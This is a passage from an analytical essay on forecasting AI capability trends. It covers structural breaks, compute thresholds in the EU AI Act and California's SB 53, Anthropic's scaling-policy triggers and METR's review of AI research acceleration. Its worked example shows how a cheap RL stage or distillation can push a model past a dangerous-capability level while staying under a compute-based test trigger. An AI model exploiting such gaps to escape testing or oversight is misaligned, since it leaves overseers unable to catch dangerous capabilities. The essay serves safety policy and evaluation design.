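Fitting a boundary to the best scores protects a forecast from bad recipes, but a better recipe still breaks it. Distillation, RL and longer answers can raise the best scores without adding to the pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a new kind of recipe would show up as an unusual number of models above the old boundary.

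How quickly that signal appears depends on the number of new models. If 2% of models normally exceed the boundary and 50 arrive in a quarter, one should exceed it by chance, and the probability of four or more is below 2%. If a new recipe raised the share to 20%, four or more would be almost certain, but if it raised the share only to 4%, the probability would be 14%. Closely related models would make the signal less reliable because they tend to succeed or fail together.

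### Detecting a break

Economists have long dealt with structural breaks, which are changes in the relationship behind a data series. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) observes that economic forecasts tend to do well in normal times and fail during large shocks, when people need them most. In February 2022, the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would be 5.5% in the first quarter of 2023, but it was 10.2%.

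The usual first step is to test whether a break has already happened. Ho and colleagues tried this on AI capabilities by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the best models and comparing the slopes before and after the bend. In simulations where the rate of progress suddenly doubled, they could detect the change within two to three months with moderate noise. Noisier scores delayed detection much more than a smaller acceleration did. The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no change.

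Suppose one year in three contains a break and the detector catches every one. With that false-alarm rate, only about 57% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

In the real data, the slope rose 1.95-fold at the April 2024 bend, just short of the team's threshold of a twofold increase. A forecaster who followed the rule strictly would therefore have reported no acceleration. With a lower threshold, the forecaster would have detected it, but false alarms would also have been more common.

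### Adapting after a break

A forecaster who knows of a break must decide how much of the older data to keep. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. Averaging all 500 gives an estimate halfway between the old and new means, while averaging only the last 250 gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of the new mean.

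The same trade-off gives a rule for small samples. Suppose there are m observations before the break and n after it, each with noise of standard deviation σ, and the mean has shifted by Δ. Pooling all the data reduces the expected squared error only if

Δ² < σ²·(1/m + 1/n)

Suppose a forecaster has ten models from the old recipe and one from the new, with noise of 2 points on the ECI. Including the old models improves the estimate of the trend's new level only if the change of recipe shifted that level by less than 2.1 points. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points, so a forecaster who recognized the break could have reset the level of the trend after a single new model.

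The new slope takes longer to estimate. With the same noise, four new models spread evenly over six months give a slope estimate with a standard error of 5.4 points a year, which is too large to distinguish reliably between the old pace of 6 and the later pace of 14. Eight models over a full year reduce the error to 2.2. So for several months after a break, the best available forecast starts at the right level but has a very uncertain slope.

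Breaks can also be gradual or hard to date, so many economic forecasters use a moving window of recent data instead of trying to locate the break. In tests on monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 120 to 240 months worked best. Shorter windows gave noisy estimates, and longer ones included too much outdated data. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) derives a similar tradeoff for more complex models, including neural networks. AI forecasters have far less choice of window length, since Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models uses only 13 record-setting models.

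Forecasters can also average several forecasts. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) combines forecasts from windows of different lengths, so that short windows pick up recent changes and long ones reduce noise. A forecaster unsure whether the ECI will rise by 6 or 14 points a year could predict 10. After 18 months, this forecast would be 6 points off in either case, compared with 12 for choosing the wrong rate. But in a simulation with breaks, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) found an equal-weighted average less robust than two methods that set the weights by recent performance.

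Averaging forecasts helps only if one of them resembles what happens next. Averaging the best of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared would be a sensible way to forecast 2028, but no average of curves fitted before September 2024 could have included the jump that reasoning models caused.

### Foreseeing a break

Detection and adaptation begin after a break, so a forecaster who wants to anticipate one needs some idea of why recipes change. In a related argument from 1976, now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas said that a relationship observed under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Reliable predictions about a new policy therefore require a model of how people make decisions.

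Pesaran and Smith describe a forecast that failed for a similar reason. In August 2022, the Bank of England anticipated a rise in energy prices but not the government's response to it, and so overestimated inflation.

Scaling fits also describe the results of people's decisions. When developers switched from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to Hoffmann and colleagues', the new fit changed how they trained the models that would supply the next data points. The cost of running models changed training practice again by encouraging overtraining.

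A forecaster who tracks these incentives can sometimes tell where a break is likely. While RL used little compute, labs could expand it at little expense, so it was an obvious candidate for rapid growth once it began to work. But a forecaster could not have used the same reasoning to predict how many points RL would add to a capability index, or in which month.

### What an assumed break rate does to a forecast

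A forecaster who can't predict individual breaks can still allow for them. If breaks arrive at random, once every 2.5 years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/2.5). For an 18-month forecast, that is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. The chance of two or more in the same period is 12%.

As an example, suppose the trend is 14 ECI points a year and, without breaks, the error in an 18-month forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points. The central forecast is then a rise of 21 points, with a 90% interval from 16 to 26. If each break adds 5 points on average, close to the jump from reasoning models, with a standard deviation of 3, the 90% interval becomes 17 to 34. This interval is about 1.8 times as wide, with nearly all of the extra width on the upper side, but the median forecast rises by only about 2 points.

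This example assumes that breaks raise capability without changing the slope. A break that also steepened the trend would raise the upper end. Breaks that slow progress, for instance because developers run out of suitable training data, would reduce the lower end.

A forecast for a single benchmark also depends on whether the score follows a predictable curve. If the 39% rate of predictable curves from Lourie and colleagues applied and were independent of breaks, the chance of having a predictable curve and no break for 18 months would be 0.39 × 0.55, or about 21%. A forecast could still be right in the other 79% of cases, but partly by luck. Better methods such as hinting could raise the chance of a predictable curve without affecting the chance of a break.

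The break rate is very uncertain. One estimate, a break every 2.5 years, comes from counting four in the past decade: the transformer, Chinchilla's rule, mixture-of-experts designs and RL for reasoning. With only four events, the standard 95% interval runs from one break every 9 years to about one a year.

| Length of forecast | Chance of a break at one per 2.5 years | At the low end of the interval | At the high end |
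|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 5% | 40% |
| 12 months | 33% | 10% | 64% |
| 18 months | 45% | 15% | 78% |
| 36 months | 70% | 28% | 95% |

The number of breaks is also a matter of judgment. Counting the last two changes as one break gives three breaks and a 36% chance of another within 18 months, while counting them separately and adding better data and distillation gives six breaks and a 59% chance. Breaks may not be independent either, since several of these changes came close together around 2024. If one new technique makes others more useful, breaks will come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, and the risk will be highest just after a break, when forecasters have the least data on the new trend.

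A forecaster can publish the forecast interval that assumes no breaks in the scaling trend separately from the assumed rate and size of breaks. Readers who expect more frequent or larger breaks can then recalculate the forecast.

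## What happens to safety thresholds and assurance claims

Safety rules depend on the same relation between compute and capability as forecasts do. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute relies on models below that threshold being less capable. A developer that retests its models only after a large rise in compute assumes that smaller rises change little. Both assumptions are reasonable while the training recipe stays the same, but if a new recipe changes the relation between compute and capability, they can leave a dangerous model untested.

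### Compute thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

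Each law also defines which computation to count. The AI Act does this in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, which says to include all computation meant to improve the model before deployment.

| Compute used for | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts |
| RL | counts under the general wording | counts by name |
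| Generating synthetic text, including a teacher's answers | counts | not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Reasoning while the model answers users | does not count | does not count |

Whether a model is covered can depend on these details. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, so it crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its later stages, mostly RL, add another 3 × 10^24. The hypothetical distilled student with 8 billion parameters stays far below the threshold unless the count includes its teacher's own training. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that covered frontier models and also models distilled from them, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

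Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The RL run that produced R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3's base model took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Another company could have done the same to the published weights and stayed far below the limit.

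### The case for a cheap first filter

A compute threshold has advantages that capability tests lack. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they know before training ends which duties will apply. An auditor can check the reported compute against hardware records without running the model. The threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small companies, which could not afford extensive safety testing and mostly train models far behind the frontier.

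The main criticism of a fixed compute threshold is that models below it become more capable as training recipes improve. If efficiency rises 3-fold a year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 10^25 in about two years. If it rises 10-fold a year, that will happen in one year. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the original GPT-4 with training compute well under the EU threshold, while GPT-4 used about twice the threshold.

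Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

Missing a dangerous model is also much worse than flagging a weak one. A weak model above the compute threshold gets some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous one below it may not be tested at all. This favours a low threshold followed by capability tests that can quickly clear harmless models. A compute threshold is a sensible first filter when used this way, but it is misleading to treat a model's position below it as evidence that the model is safe.

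### From fourfold compute to doubled progress

AI companies set their own triggers for testing, and these have influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

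The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the company moved away from using compute to trigger assessments. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute was a better measure than raw FLOP because it includes gains from the training recipe, although any estimate of it holds only for a particular scale and reference recipe.

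The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between the models tested and the capability level of concern. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be. The company had also found that new research could make specific methods outdated.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets no compute threshold for retesting. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These triggers can apply to models trained with any recipe, but unlike a FLOP count, they rely on the company's judgment.

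One capability threshold in the policy depends partly on the pace of AI progress. AI meets it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. The second condition requires progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

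In the policy's example of doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in the baseline year, so effective compute rises 9-fold. At twice that pace, two baseline years of growth happen in one year, and effective compute rises 81-fold (9 × 9). Under the older rule, a fourfold rise in effective compute would have prompted an assessment after about 7.6 months at the baseline pace and 3.8 months at the doubled pace.

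### How a fourfold margin fails

Suppose a developer has tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP on a set of dangerous tasks. The model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the developer treats 30% as the level of concern. Earlier models' success rates rose by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The developer therefore claims that any model trained with up to four times as much compute lacks the dangerous capability. The following four steps show how an RL stage can make this claim false.

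1. The scaling fit predicts that four times the compute will add 9 points. That gives 19%, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.
2. The developer then adds an RL stage that takes 4% as much compute as pretraining. The total is now 1.04 times the tested compute, so the claim still covers the model.
3. The old model succeeded in one attempt in ten, which is often enough for RL to find successful answers and reinforce them. In the Qwen experiments of Cheng and colleagues, a short RL run usually made one attempt about as good as four attempts by the base model. If every task has a 10% success rate, four attempts give 34%.
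4. The model is now above the level of concern, although it has used almost none of the fourfold margin.

Training on a teacher model's answers can have the same effect with even less compute. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter teacher that already has the capability writes 400,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and a student with 100 billion active parameters trains on them. Writing the answers and training on them takes about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original run. The earlier models had no such teacher, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much one can add.

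The fourfold margin covers errors in forecasts from the old scaling curve, but a model no longer follows that curve after either of these changes. The step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 improved capability at least as much as a fourfold rise in compute would have, but it used little extra compute and took less than a month. A rule requiring a new test after a fourfold rise in raw compute or after six months would therefore not have triggered one.

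A rule based on effective compute could have covered R1, but the developer would first have had to measure the effect of the new training stage, which requires testing the model anyway.

### Watching the trend itself

Anthropic also tracks capability directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. It fits one line to the scores of its best models before some date and another to the scores of those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean the rate of progress had doubled. This method needs no record of compute or training stages, so it picks up the effect of a new recipe as soon as a model has been scored.

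In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, by comparing the slope of capability scores before and after a break. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.3) with the break at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between those two models. Over two months, an error of 2 points in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year.

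Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that the gains exceeded the earlier trend but attributes them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concludes that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, though Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year, putting it about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only about 1 point above the line. This made a one-off jump look more likely than a lasting acceleration. But an acceleration was still possible, because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score wasn't enough to tell how fast the company's frontier was moving.

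### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More evidence came from METR's outside review of Anthropic's internal data, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

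METR plotted AECI scores for released and unreleased models, dating the unreleased ones by when most Anthropic employees got access. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7, and that a single jump at Mythos could still explain the scores of the public models alone.

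The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

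Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

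Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the 80% figure. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

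Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was accelerating research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In November, Cotra reports, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

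In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether progress is above or below a threshold of 2. If the policy's safeguards depend on that distinction, the company can defend either answer for months while it collects more data. A safer rule would require the safeguards once the interval includes the threshold, though this would cause some false alarms.

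### A research feedback loop or a late recipe change

The acceleration has another possible explanation. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by separating the ECI trend by company. The 2024 bend was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, with no similar change at Anthropic, whose slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, the later break may simply be the effect of large-scale RL for reasoning reaching Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI.

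The industry-wide ECI record fits this account because it shows no second bend after 2024. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, so the account holds only if Anthropic greatly expanded RL well after first using it. METR also saw internal evidence about the causes, which nostalgebraist could not see.

A mixture of causes seems likely. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. The steeper slope would be a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

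The cause matters for safety because it affects how fast progress will be later. If Anthropic adopted a new recipe late, progress should continue at the new pace until the recipe's gains run out. If the cause is research done by AI, better models speed up the work on their successors, and the pace should keep rising. Both causes could produce the same slope ratio, so Anthropic's policy has a separate condition about the cause.

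### Why AI research could shorten the life of a fit

If AI is responsible for the faster pace, recipe changes may also become more frequent. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a 3-fold gain in a normal year, for a total of 9-fold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress, or 81-fold, in one year. If compute still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement. Cotra makes a similar calculation and estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.

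She then estimates how much more research labour this takes. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute grows no faster, progress rises with the square root of labour. Increasing progress 2- to 3-fold would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR treated that as very loose evidence.

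One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more. More experiments mean more chances of finding a data source, training stage or architecture that breaks the current scaling fit.

If breaks come once every 2.5 years on average, the chance of at least one within 18 months is 45%. That would rise to 70% if breaks came twice as often, and to 83% if they came three times as often. These higher figures assume that large changes speed up as much as small ones, which may not happen. AI might mostly help researchers find many modest improvements, which would add up to faster progress without a sudden break.

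Compute could also hold back large changes. Davidson argues that a twofold acceleration without a matching rise in compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that shortages could still appear later, particularly if the best new algorithms work only at larger scales. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

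### Wording a claim that can hold

An assurance claim can still hold after a recipe change only if it specifies which recipes it covers. Anthropic moved toward this in its 2025 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which extended its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The failed claim about fourfold compute could be rewritten along these lines:

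> This claim covers models that have the same architecture, data sources, teachers and training stages as the tested model, up to four times its pretraining compute, and no more RL compute. They will score below 30% on this test in single attempts of up to 100,000 tokens with the listed tools. The claim expires after four months.

Certain events should void the claim before it expires:

- The developer adds a training stage, or extends an existing one to a new kind of task.
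- The model learns from a new teacher or from text that a stronger model wrote.
- Users get a higher token limit, more attempts or better tools than the testers had.
- A model scores outside the range that the fit predicted, even if nobody knows why.

The last condition covers changes that the developer didn't think to list. It also makes the claim easier to check, because an outsider can compare a score with a published range without knowing how the developer trained the model.

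After any new training stage, the developer has to test the model again, however little compute the stage took. A full assessment after every small adjustment would be too expensive, so the developer could run a short test first and repeat the full assessment only if scores change by more than their usual noise. The short test should include some of the dangerous tasks, since RL can raise one ability while leaving a general capability index almost unchanged.

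Testers can also give a model many attempts at each task to look for capabilities that a later training stage might bring out. In the example, the original model succeeded in 10% of single attempts. With 16 attempts per task, it would have succeeded at least once on 81% of tasks. Because that is far above the 30% limit, the developer would have known that a short RL run might be enough to cross it. A low score over many attempts would be more reassuring, though a long RL run or a strong teacher could still add abilities that sampling does not reveal.

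METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

An assurance claim about an open-weight model also has to cover the further training that others could plausibly add. Once the weights are public, anyone can add an RL stage or train the model on a teacher model's answers, and the developer may never learn that a condition of the claim no longer holds. Before release, the developer would need to do some of this training itself and test the result.
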